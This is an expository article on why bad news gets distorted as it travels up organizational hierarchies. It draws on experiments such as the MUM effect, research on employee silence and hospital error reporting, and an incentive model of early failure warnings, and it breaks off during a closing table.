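# Punishment of bad news and the distortion of information passed up hierarchies

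## What it means for bad news to be distorted on its way up

Upward distortion is any withholding, delaying, softening or falsifying of information on its way from subordinates to superiors. It happens in companies, armies, ministries and hospitals, and it does most harm when the information concerns a failure, because the people with the authority to act then learn of the problem late or never. Fear of blame is a common cause, since subordinates who expect to suffer for reporting bad news have a reason to withhold it or make it sound better. Their superiors then make decisions based on a false understanding of the facts.

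### The chain of reports

A hierarchy is an organization in which each member answers to a superior, who usually answers to another, up to a head or a board. This chain carries orders down and reports up. Hardly anyone at the top of a large organization sees the work itself. An engineer tells a team leader what happened on a test bench, the team leader tells a department head, and the chief executive learns only what the department head chooses to put in a monthly summary.

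Much of the filtering of information on its way up is useful. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) points out that organizations expect their members to filter, since no superior could use everything that subordinates know. Filtering becomes a problem when it removes important information. Barndt cites two laboratory studies in which people played managers and project staff, after independent judges had marked which items of information were important. The players passed only 63 to 77 percent of the important items to their immediate superior, even though no real careers were at stake. Fear does not explain all of this loss, which Barndt also attributes to hurried conversations and to staff not knowing what their superior needs.

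Fulk and Mani, who study communication between superiors and subordinates, define distortion as the modifying of messages on their way to a receiver. The term also has to cover messages that arrive too late and messages that nobody sends, because these leave the superior just as misinformed. A summary that omits a failed safety test is distorted, but omitting details the superior has no use for is ordinary filtering.

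In each reporting relationship, economists call the person who sets the task and the rewards the principal, and the person who does the work and knows more about it the agent. *Agency Theory*, a reference entry from Newcastle University, describes the underlying question as how to ensure that those entrusted with decisions act in the best interests of those they represent. A department head is an agent to the chief executive and a principal to the team leader, so the same person may be hiding one failure from the chief executive while not hearing about another from the team leader.

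Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, give the example of a research project manager who knows far better than the chief executive whether the timetable is realistic and whether the product can work. Because the manager's interests may differ from the chief executive's, the chief executive can receive "incomplete, inaccurate, or delayed information". Levitt and Snyder add, on evidence they call anecdotal, that information is least likely to travel upward when it is bad, which is when knowing early would help most. They think early warning could have averted many of the large trading losses at investment banks, such as those that led to the collapse of Barings.

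### Withholding, delaying, softening, falsifying

Suppose an engineer is testing the safety switch that cuts the current when a new electric heater gets too hot. The switch fails in three of twenty trials. The launch is nine days away, the shops have their stock, and the engineer's manager has told the board that the product is ready.

An honest report would tell the manager that day about the three failures and the risk of fire. The engineer withholds the news if she files the result and tells nobody. She delays it if she waits until after the launch to tell her manager, perhaps because she has persuaded herself that she should repeat the trials first. She softens it if she writes that testing "raised some questions about the switch", which is true but too mild to stop a launch. She falsifies it if she records twenty passes.

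Only the last of these requires a lie. The engineer can do the others by making only true statements or by saying nothing, which makes them easier to defend at a later inquiry and easier on her conscience. They are also hard for a manager to recognize. Repeating a trial may be good engineering, so a manager who sees a second round of tests cannot tell whether the engineer is being careful or delaying bad news. Whichever course the engineer takes, the manager believes on the day of the launch that the switch works.

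The Ford Pinto, an American car of the 1970s with a potentially dangerous design flaw, offers a real parallel. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* asked a senior Ford official whether anyone had told Lee Iacocca, an executive vice president closely involved in the launch, when the flaw first came to light. "Hell no," the official answered, in an account retold in Harvard Business Review (2011). "That person would have been fired." The official also said that whenever a problem meant a delay, Iacocca's response was to say to read the product objectives and get back to work. This is one unnamed person's recollection, and the firing is a guess about what would have happened. But subordinates can only guess how bad news will be received, and their guess can keep them quiet whether or not it is correct.

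### Punishment for failure and punishment for reporting

The engineer may fear punishment for failure or punishment for reporting. Punishment for failure is a penalty for the bad outcome itself, whoever reveals it. If she designed the switch, her manager may hold the faulty design against her, and would do so even if a colleague had found the fault. Punishment for reporting is a penalty for revealing a bad outcome, whether or not the person who reveals it caused it. If somebody else designed the switch and she only ran the trials, a lost bonus or a reputation for being difficult can only be punishment for reporting.

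Laboratory experiments have found a mild form of punishment for reporting bad news, even when the messenger is not at fault. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people regard bearers of bad news. In one, a messenger told participants the result of a random drawing, and participants rated the messenger as relatively unlikeable when the news was bad. Bystanders did not attract the same dislike. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and it was associated with a belief that the messenger had meant harm. It eased when participants learned that the messenger's motives were kind. A low rating from a stranger is much milder than dismissal, but a manager can act on a dislike in ways the participants could not, and few managers expect a failed test nine days before a launch.

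People's willingness to report bad news also depends on who is responsible for it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008), people were more willing to tell their own management that a software project was in trouble when an outside vendor was at fault, provided that the vendor could not hide the problem entirely. This is consistent with the idea that people stay silent partly because they fear being blamed.

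In a real organization, a subordinate usually cannot tell punishment for a failure from punishment for reporting it. The manager learns of the failure through the report, and an angry manager rarely explains which of the two caused the anger. Past cases do not settle the matter either. Suppose ten engineers have each had a failure. Five report it and five hide it, but one of the hidden failures is later discovered. The manager penalizes all six engineers whose failures are known, and only for having failed. Their colleagues see that five of the six had reported their failures, and conclude that reporting gets people punished. As practical advice, the conclusion is sound, because everyone who reported a failure was penalized and four of the five who hid one were not.

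Reporting bad news is even harder when blame follows no visible pattern. In *Moral Mazes Redux*, Jackall (2009) looks back on his field study of managers in American corporations in the 1980s and writes that people in the upper levels of organizations very often experience the allocation of credit and blame as arbitrary, even capricious. Someone who cannot tell why people are penalized has little choice but to treat any connection with bad news as dangerous.

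### When concealment pays

Suppose a subordinate would lose r by reporting a failure now. If she conceals it, there is a chance q that it later comes to light and someone traces it to her, and she would then face a penalty c. In this simple model, she conceals the failure when r is greater than q times c.

The rule comes from the economics of law enforcement. In the model in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), people who have caused harm report it to the authorities if and only if the sanction for reporting is no larger than the probability of an examination times the sanction for being found out. Kaplow and Shavell note that the rule still holds when conduct only risks harm, as with a firm that takes precautions against a spill and must report one if it happens. The engineer's position is close to that firm's.

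If r = 10, q = 0.2 and c = 30, in any unit such as days of pay, the engineer loses 10 by reporting and an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 by concealing. So she conceals, even though the penalty for a hidden failure is three times the penalty for a reported one.

A manager who suspects as much may decide to double both penalties. The penalty for reporting is now 20, and the expected penalty for concealing is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The engineer still conceals, and her gain from doing so has grown from 4 to 8. Multiplying both penalties by the same number doesn't change which option has the larger expected penalty, so harsher punishment all round does not produce honesty. But the expected penalty for having a failure has risen from 6 to 12, which gives engineers a reason to take more care, so the manager may end up with fewer failures but still not be told about any of them.

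Changes that act on only one side of the comparison can tip it:

| What the manager changes | r | q | c | q × c | Cheaper course for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Conceal |
| Doubles both penalties | 20 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Conceal |
| Doubles only the penalty for a hidden failure | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Report |
| Halves the cost of reporting | 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Report |
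| Doubles the chance of discovery | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | Report |

A person who reports her own failure can be punished for the failure and for the report, so r includes both punishments. The penalty c includes the punishment for failure, plus anything the superior adds for concealment. If a manager never punishes reports, adds nothing for concealment, and punishes every failure at 10, whether it is reported or discovered, then r and c are both 10. With q at 0.2, the engineer's expected punishment is only 2 if she conceals the failure, compared with 10 if she reports it. Punishment for failure is therefore enough by itself to give her a reason to conceal it, as long as discovery is uncertain.

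The same arithmetic applies to softening. Suppose the vague memo about "some questions" irritates the engineer's manager, a penalty of 3 for her. If a heater later burns down a house, she can produce the memo, and her penalty is 12 instead of 30. Her expected penalty with the memo is then 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.4, compared with 6 for silence and 10 for a plain report. The figures are invented, but they show how a hedged warning can suit a subordinate better than either a plain report or silence. Delay works differently because it tends to raise r, since a report on the seventh day has to include an admission that she knew on the first.

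Herbert Simon described much of this in words long before the economists modeled it. In Barndt's summary of Simon's 1957 account, information moves upward when telling it has no unpleasant consequences for the sender, when the superior would find out anyway, or when the superior needs it to deal with those higher up and would be embarrassed without it. In the model, these conditions correspond to a low r, a high q and a high c, respectively.

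Experiments suggest that people consider both r and q, but that the weight they give each varies from place to place. In *Reporting bad news about software projects*, Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003) ran matching experiments in the United States and Singapore, examining whether reporting was likely to bring reward or punishment and whether a person could keep hiding the problem over time. The American participants seemed more sensitive to reward and punishment, while the Singaporean participants seemed more sensitive to the chance of hiding the problem. The researchers attributed this difference to individualist and collectivist culture, but a comparison of only two countries is weak evidence for that explanation.

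The chance of discovery, q, depends largely on how the work is organized. It rises when a second team repeats the test, when the results are stored in a shared record under the engineer's name, or when the product will fail quickly and in public. It falls when only one person has seen the data, when the fault takes years to appear, or when so many people worked on the design that nobody can say who was responsible.

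Changing jobs also lowers q, the chance that the engineer is penalized for concealment. Jackall observes that few bureaucracies have any formal system for tracking blame, so managers on their way up "can outrun their mistakes" and leave others to answer for them. Suppose the faulty switch has a 50 percent chance of being discovered, and the engineer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she will have moved on by then. Then q is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as in the example. If she expected to stay in her post, q would be 0.5, her expected loss from concealment would be 15, and she would report the fault. Jackall's fieldwork establishes that managers know they can escape blame this way, but not how often they do.

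The rule assumes that the engineer is indifferent to risk, but many people would accept a sure penalty somewhat above 6 to avoid a gamble on 30. It also assumes that she cares only about herself. If the thought of a fire troubles her as much as a penalty of 5 would, silence is as bad for her as a penalty of 11, and she speaks up. Her decision also depends on what she believes r to be, and her superior may influence that belief without meaning to. Levitt and Snyder open their paper with the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who after a run of failures asked his staff to tell him exactly what was wrong with him and his studio, "even if it means losing your job".

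Three bodies of research help explain where r, q and c come from in practice. Management scholars study why employees keep quiet about problems. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to the widespread withholding of concerns by an organization's members. Economists such as Levitt and Snyder work out which contracts would lead an agent to warn early that a project is likely to fail. Historians have studied how Soviet managers falsified production accounts, and Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, treats how truthful to be as one of the many choices those managers had to optimize to satisfy their political masters.

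## Why employees keep quiet about problems they have seen

Apart from any risk to their careers, employees hesitate to report failures because people dislike giving bad news, even when they did not cause it and the listener has no power over them.

### The MUM effect

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this reluctance in 1970 and called it the MUM effect, short for keeping mum about undesirable messages. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. Each of 36 participants was busy with a dummy task when an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for some good news or, in other sessions, some bad news. After the experimenters left, an actor playing the absent participant walked in. Thirty-five of the 36 mentioned the message to call home.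 When the news was good, 82 percent also said so. When it was bad, only 26 percent did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people hold back bad news from everyone or only from the person it concerns. A participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, the news came by phone, and one of them returned. When the bystander returned, 85 percent of participants mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad. When the person expecting the news returned, all of them relayed good news but only half relayed bad news. In an office, the same pattern would let a whole team discuss a failure that its manager has not heard about.

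Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to pass budget decisions on to the supervisors below them. They predicted that the students would distance themselves from bad news by delivering refusals by memo or telephone, but the students chose face-to-face meetings significantly more often than either. Head and colleagues point out that the students had a managerial role and an explicit instruction to pass the news on. An assigned duty to report may therefore weaken the MUM effect, although the students were giving bad news to people below them, who could not punish them for it.

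Messengers may hesitate because they dread upsetting the listener, or because they fear that the listener will think less of them. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, finds that earlier experiments mostly support the second explanation. In Dibble's first experiment, with 165 participants, people had to tell a friend or a stranger the score on a sham test. Those with a low score to report took longer to start talking, whether or not the listener was a friend. Videotapes also showed that messengers softened the news slightly by questioning the test's validity, but only when the score was low.

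Fear of making a bad impression does not fully explain why people withhold bad news. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People who found them returned more of the postcards with favorable messages than of those with unfavorable ones, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders were anonymous, so they had no reason to fear the recipient's opinion.

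Messengers who do fear the recipient's opinion have good reason to, because John and colleagues found that people dislike even blameless bearers of bad news. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) reports that in their random drawing for a $2 prize, the messenger only read out a number that somebody else had picked from a hat. Another experiment offered 50 cents for guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Losers said that the researcher who gave them the result had been hoping they would guess wrong. John and colleagues think that people try to make sense of chance events by attributing intentions to whoever is nearest. In one of the experiments, participants also judged the bearer of bad news to be less competent, which would worry an engineer more than being disliked. However, the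 stakes were tiny, and in some of the experiments participants only imagined the scene, such as a nurse giving them a biopsy result.

### Ambition and trust

The person who hears an employee's bad news often also decides whether that employee gets promoted. According to Barndt, the main finding of William Read's 1962 study of upward communication in industrial companies was that more upwardly mobile subordinates reported less accurately to their superiors. The obvious explanation is that someone who wants promotion has more to lose from a superior's bad opinion.

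Later researchers only partly confirmed this. Athanassiades (1973) found in two occupational groups that subordinates distorted information more if they had a strong drive to rise or felt insecure. But O'Reilly (1978) found only weak statistical support for a link with ambition, and Burchette and colleagues (1977), who studied four organizations, concluded that ambition mattered little. By contrast, all the studies of trust that Barndt reviews, including Read's, found a strong link between subordinates' trust in their superior and more open or accurate reporting. These correlations don't show which came first. A manager's bad reaction to one honest report may cause the subordinate both to lose trust and to withhold the next report. O'Reilly also found that even subordinates who trust their superior have some bias against passing on unfavorable information.

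### What employees keep to themselves

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, whom they recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them, or 85 percent, had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a superior even though they thought it important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up, and 23 percent said flatly that they did not.

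The 85 percent figure covers anything a person had ever felt unable to raise, including pay (27.5 percent of respondents) and their own careers (20 percent), so it is not the share of employees who hide failures. On matters closer to hidden failures, 37.5 percent had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, 35 percent about problems with how the organization worked or ideas for improving it, and 20 percent about ethics or fairness. A man at a not-for-profit said that staff generally did not tell the project directors about "holes in the research process".

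Most respondents gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | Share of the 40 respondents |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
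| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

More people mentioned a fear of being labeled or damaging relationships than a fear of losing a job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues suggest how the smaller harms lead to the larger ones. Once colleagues see someone as a troublemaker, they trust that person less and leave them out of discussions. The person then has trouble getting information and cooperation, does the job less well, and becomes less likely to be promoted. If they are right, employees can be punished for reporting a problem without anyone deciding to punish them. A manager could sincerely say that nobody in the department has suffered for speaking up, even though the people who did have fallen behind in their careers.

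Milliken and colleagues call this chain speculative. The sample is small, and the respondents were mostly young volunteers who knew the interviews were about speaking up, a topic that may have attracted people with a grievance. But Milliken and colleagues think American MBA students like to see themselves as outspoken, so respondents may have understated how often they kept quiet.

Lack of rank, the most common reason in the table, has some experimental support. Morrison, See and Pan conducted a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. According to a summary by New York University's business school, people who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold concerns, but much less so when they saw their supervisor as open to input.

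### Fear and futility

An employee may keep quiet because speaking up is dangerous or because it is useless, and a manager who deals with only one of these may hear nothing new. The engineer with the faulty heater switch stood to lose 10 by reporting it and an average of 6 by concealing it. A conscience worth 5 was enough to make her speak, but only on the assumption that her report would prevent a fire. Let p be the chance that it would, and let v be the value she places on preventing one. She reports when

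q × c + p × v > r

If q × c is 6, v is 5 and r is 10, she speaks up only if p is above 0.8. If she expects her manager to launch the heater anyway and puts p at 0.1, the left side is only 6.5, so she says nothing.

Many of the concerns in the interviews were about other people's conduct, and nobody was likely to penalize the respondents for keeping quiet about them. In such cases q × c is zero, and the employee speaks only if p × v is greater than r. Suppose that v is still 5 and that her manager starts reacting calmly to bad news, which cuts r from 10 to 1 because she now risks only an awkward conversation. If she still puts p at 0.1, then p × v is 0.5 and she stays silent. If the manager instead starts acting on reports but still loses his temper, p rises to 0.9 and p × v to 4.5, but r is still 10 and she stays silent. She speaks only if the manager changes both, so that p × v is 4.5 and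 r is 1. A reporting immunity, which reduces or removes the penalty for a failure that the person involved reports promptly, directly lowers only r.

It is hard to tell from interviews whether fear or futility matters more. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, people mentioned some form of fear more often than futility, and they may find it easier to call a report pointless than to admit they were afraid. But some answers were clearly about futility. A man in the entertainment industry said the trouble was his superiors' inability to hear him, and asked, "how hard do you push?"

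### How a whole organization falls silent

Of the 34 people who had kept a concern to themselves, 26 suggested that their colleagues knew about it and were also uneasy about raising it. Morrison and Milliken developed their theory of organizational silence to explain why so many people in one organization keep quiet about the same things, and it starts with managers. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of the theory, Morrison and Milliken argue that managers feel threatened by negative feedback, especially from subordinates, because it suggests weakness. They tend to ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever gave it.

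Managers also hold beliefs that make it easy to dismiss what they hear. They may assume that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. A manager with these beliefs who hears an objection to a planned change will conclude that the employee feels threatened by the change or has not understood it. Morrison and Milliken expect such beliefs to take hold most firmly where the top team has been together for a long time, where it differs from the workforce in race, gender or age, and where the organization competes on low cost. They expect the same in organizations with many levels, where top managers rarely meet junior staff and so trust them less. (Extra levels also give a warning more chances to weaken on the way up.)

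Managers who expect to learn little from employees keep decisions at the top and rarely survey the staff. When they do want an opinion, they ask people who are likely to agree with them. Employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm the managers' beliefs about them.

Employees work out together whether speaking up is safe or worthwhile, largely from secondhand stories. Suppose someone criticizes a policy and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. The two events may be unrelated, but colleagues connect them and spread the story until everyone believes that critics get punished. Similarly, a few ignored suggestions can persuade people that management ignores all suggestions. Such beliefs spread fastest where staff are similar to each other, stay for years and depend on each other's work. Managers hear no objections and may take the silence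 for agreement.

Morrison and Milliken assembled this theory from other people's research and did not test the whole sequence, but some parts have support. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. In *Critical upward feedback in organisations* (2003), Tourish and Robson found that informal feedback to senior managers was mostly absent, and too positive where it existed. The senior managers overestimated how much of it they received, discouraged criticism and would not consider that the feedback might be distorted.

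Employees also bring some of their caution with them from elsewhere. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, describe beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted and do not test. They identified these beliefs in interviews at a large corporation, then used surveys to see whether other workers held them. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary, lists five:

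- The boss identifies with the way things are done now, and will hear a suggested change as personal criticism.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

These beliefs helped explain silence that other factors did not. Several of them also distort the information passed up in specific ways. An engineer who thinks she needs solid data before speaking up will keep repeating her trials while the launch approaches. One who avoids embarrassing her manager will mention the failed switch in private, where no one else hears and the manager can more easily let the matter drop.

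Beliefs of this kind may not feel like fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson, who write that people sometimes experience their unwillingness to speak as "a sense of inappropriateness". They trace these beliefs partly to early socialization and argue that they can keep people quiet even where speaking up is objectively safe. The beliefs are also hard to correct, because employees who never speak up never find out how their own boss would have reacted.

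### Reported errors in hospitals

If people keep quiet about problems, the number they report is a poor guide to the number that exist. The best-known evidence comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), organizational researcher Amy Edmondson's study of medication errors in eight nursing units at two teaching hospitals. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Across the units, they found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors that harmed or could have harmed a patient per thousand patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their unit, and 159 of 289 people replied.

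The investigators found more errors in the units that staff rated more highly. Across the eight units, the error rate correlated at 0.74 with the nurse manager's coaching and at 0.76 with the unit's perceived performance. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the units ranked in exactly the same order on both measures.) Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain the pattern, which at face value implies that good leadership was causing mistakes.

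Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors, and some of the data support it. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from staff reports, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the chart review, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. If the better-led units had been more careless, the correlation should have been strong for both kinds of error. Harmful drug reactions that involved no mistake, which nobody had reason to conceal, showed no relationship with leadership.

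A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. The manager of the unit that ranked highest for openness considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. At the other extreme, under the most authoritarian manager, a nurse who had harmed a patient said the manager's reaction left her feeling "on trial".

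Eight units is a very small sample, and the survey questions most directly about willingness to report correlated more weakly with the error rates (0.55 and 0.44), with neither correlation statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledges that she could not separate the errors a unit made from the errors it revealed. The study gives strong reason to doubt that a low error count means a unit is safer, though it does not establish that open units are safer.

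Suppose one unit makes 10 errors and reports 80 percent of them, while another makes 20 and reports 20 percent. The hospital's records will show 8 errors in the first unit and 4 in the second. An administrator who praises the second unit for its safety record is rewarding the more dangerous unit and encouraging the first to report less.

Edmondson's later work developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes, ask questions and raise problems without being humiliated or punished. It is a property of the team more than of the organization. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson called the differences between units in the same hospital "very much a local phenomenon" and said they depend a lot on particular doctors and nurse managers. The theory of organizational silence attributes silence mostly to top management, so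 it has difficulty explaining why units under the same top management can differ greatly in how openly they discuss mistakes.

*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, a scoping review from 2023, includes a study that found the reverse of Edmondson's pattern. Across 28 units in 20 hospitals, there were fewer unintended events where staff were more willing to report and the response to error was less punitive. The two results are compatible because openness can raise the share of errors that staff reveal and also help them catch errors and prevent later ones. Whether the count rises or falls depends on which effect is larger and on how much the count relies on voluntary reports.

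*Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*, a 2021 systematic review, found that fear of consequences is a more common barrier in East Asia and the Middle East than in the United States, where work climate comes up more often. It also found that younger and less experienced nurses were less likely to report, which fits the importance of rank in the interviews with MBA students. Lack of knowledge also keeps some staff quiet. *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026) found that many staff did not know how to report an error, or thought that only harmful ones counted. Others had reported errors and heard nothing back. One nurse had reported once or twice, "but I don't know what was done by the administration".

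Much of this research relies on what employees say about their own silence. In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks. Those who felt empowered by a good relationship with their manager reported withholding less bad news, particularly where the focus on the bottom line was less single-minded. But employees who resent their manager may give gloomy answers about both the relationship and the withholding, so the two could be correlated even if neither caused the other. Spreading the questions over three weeks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Edmondson's hospital study was less prone to this problem because the error counts, survey answers and openness rankings came from different people.

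## How pay and penalties decide whether a failure is reported early

A manager who wants to hear about failures early can pay people to report them. But the same pay also has to make people work hard, and a reward for admitting that a project is failing might encourage them to let it fail. Levitt and Snyder found that whether these two aims conflict depends on what the manager does after hearing the warning.

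### A project with a private signal

In their model, a principal hires an agent to carry out one project, and events follow a fixed order:

1. The principal offers a contract that sets the agent's pay for each possible outcome.
2. The agent puts in high or low effort. High effort costs him more, and the principal can't see which he chose.
3. The agent learns x, the project's chance of success, which nobody else can observe. High effort makes a high x more likely but does not guarantee it.
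4. The agent reports a value of x, truthfully or not.
5. The principal cancels the project or lets it continue.
6. A project that continues either succeeds and earns the principal money, or fails and loses it. The principal then pays the agent.

A report that x is low is an early warning. Both sides are risk neutral, so they value an even chance of 12 or nothing as much as a certain 6. The agent's pay cannot fall below a minimum, perhaps because of a minimum-wage law or because he is free to quit. The principal therefore cannot fine him for failing, and his only penalty is losing the bonus he would have earned by succeeding.

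The engineer with the faulty heater switch might never be found out, but in Levitt and Snyder's model, everybody sees how a continuing project turns out. An agent who hides a low x therefore can't expect a failure to go unnoticed, and hides it only because the project might still succeed. A project with an x of 0.3 succeeds three times in ten, and success earns the agent the full bonus.

### When honest reports cost nothing

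Suppose the principal never cancels a project. Levitt and Snyder prove that the cheapest way to get high effort is then to pay a fixed bonus for success and the minimum for failure, whatever the agent reported. Since the report does not affect his pay, the agent has no reason to lie, and the principal learns x without paying higher wages.

She can profit from knowing x, the chance of success, as long as everyone can still see the outcome after she responds. For example, she might license a rival technology as a backup in case her own company's version fails. The company still finishes its version, everyone sees whether it works, and the bonus still rewards effort. If the license costs 20 and would be worth 60 after a failure, she should buy it whenever (1 − x) × 60 is more than 20, or x is below two-thirds.

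This result is fragile because the agent gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth, and the model assumes that he will then be honest. Even a slight dislike of giving bad news, like the reluctance Rosen and Tesser found in their experiment, would be enough to keep him quiet, so in practice the principal would probably have to offer a small reward for reporting.

### Why cancelling a project hides the agent's effort

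Cancelling a project is an intervention, an action by the principal that prevents anyone from seeing how the work would have turned out. That outcome would have been her only evidence of the agent's effort. One agent may have idled for a year, while another worked hard and was unlucky. If both report a low x and she cancels both projects, she cannot tell them apart and has to pay them the same.

The principal also has to pay agents who warn of failure more than the minimum. An agent with a low x can always claim that it is high, keep the project going and hope for the bonus, so he will admit that x is low only if doing so pays at least as well as that gamble. But the payment also goes to agents who have a low x because they did not try. This narrows the pay gap between hard work and idleness, so the principal has to raise the bonus for success to restore it.

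The option to cancel therefore makes high effort more expensive to obtain and less valuable to the principal, since work on a project she later cancels is wasted. Levitt and Snyder conclude that a principal who can cancel will sometimes accept low effort when she would otherwise have paid for high effort. They think the same applies to milder interventions, such as adding resources to a project or even making "a well-timed phone call", because these can also change the outcome and so make it weaker evidence of effort.

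### What the contract pays

This example uses invented figures, with wages calculated from Levitt and Snyder's formulas. A success earns the principal 120 and a failure loses her 120. High effort costs the agent 1 more than low effort, and the minimum wage is 0. With low effort, every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the probability that x falls below z is z. With high effort, that probability is z squared. So x falls below 0.5 half the time with low effort but only a quarter of the time with high effort, and its average rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

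If the principal never cancels, high effort raises the chance of success by 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, so the bonus has to be 6 to cover the effort cost of 1. On average she makes 120 × 2/3 − 120 × 1/3 = 40 from the project and pays 6 × 2/3 = 4 in wages, which leaves her 36. If she could also buy the backup license, honest reports would be worth another 5.9 to her on average, with no increase in wages. Without the reports, the license would be worth nothing, since buying it every time only breaks even.

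Now suppose that she cancels every project with an x below 0.5, since these lose money on average. For a cutoff z, the formulas are:

success wage = effort cost ÷ (H − L)

wage for a reported failure = z × success wage

Here H is the average of the larger of x and the cutoff z under high effort, and L is the same average under low effort. The averages use the larger value because an agent whose x is below the cutoff is paid as if x equaled the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, H is 17/24 and L is 15/24. The difference is 1/12, so the principal pays 12 for a success and 6 for a reported failure. An agent who claims that all is well and then fails gets 0.

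The wage of 6 makes the agent report at the right moment. If x is 0.4, staying quiet is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 to him on average, so he takes the 6 and gives the warning. If x is 0.6, staying quiet is worth 7.2, so he lets the project run. If the principal paid only 3 for a reported failure, the agent would stay quiet even when x was 0.4. If she paid 9, he would abandon a project with an x of 0.7, because staying quiet would be worth only 0.7 × 12 = 8.4.

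Someone who reports a coming failure must earn more than someone who fails without warning, and no more than someone who succeeds. Levitt and Snyder prove that the principal never gains by departing from this order. The agent is rewarded for bad news only relative to failing silently, and would still rather have a good project than a bad one.

With these wages, the principal's average income from the project rises from 40 to 50 because she avoids the worst losses. Her average wage bill rises from 4 to 8.5. She keeps 41.5 instead of 36, so the warnings are worth their cost in this example.

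### Promising not to act on every warning

The principal can do slightly better by promising to continue some projects she expects to lose money. If she commits to cancelling only when x is below about 0.42, she pays about 9.6 for a success, 4.0 for a reported failure and 0 for a silent one, and keeps about 42.6. Continuing the projects with x between 0.42 and 0.5 costs her about 0.8 on average but saves about 1.9 in wages, because more projects run to the end and the outcome again shows who worked hard.

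Levitt and Snyder show that, in their model, a principal who wants high effort should always let some slightly unprofitable projects continue. Cancelling a project just below the break-even point saves almost nothing, but it still weakens the agent's incentive to work.

The promise will be hard for her to keep. Suppose an agent honestly reports an x of 0.45. He has already made his effort, and continuing would lose her 12 on average, so she would rather cancel. The agent can foresee this, and because continuing is worth 0.45 × 9.6 = 4.3 to him and cancellation only 4.0, he will report a higher x to protect the project. Once agents expect her to break the promise, the lower wages no longer produce honest reports.

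She could avoid the problem by giving the decision to the agent. If he may cancel the project himself and collect 4.0, he will do so exactly when x is below 0.42, and she never needs to know x. Levitt and Snyder mention other ways for a principal to keep herself from intervening, such as moving a team off-site with its own budget or being too busy to interfere. In theory, she could come close to the ideal result by letting a small random share of the hopeless projects run and paying a huge bonus if one succeeded. The smaller the share, the larger the bonus would have to be.

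### When the principal would rather not hear

If the principal can neither keep such a promise nor delegate the decision, the only cutoff consistent with honest reports is the break-even point of 0.5. She can then pay for both high effort and reports, pay for high effort and do without reports, or pay a flat wage. With a flat wage, the agent makes little effort but loses nothing by being honest. The table shows what the principal keeps on average when a success earns her 120, 51 or 30 and a failure costs her the same amount.

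| Arrangement | Stakes of 120 | Stakes of 51 | Stakes of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, no reports, no cancellation | 36 | 13 | 6 |
| High effort, honest reports, cancellation below 0.5 | 41.5 | 12.75 | 4 |
| High effort, honest reports, a kept promise to cancel only below the best cutoff | 42.6 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
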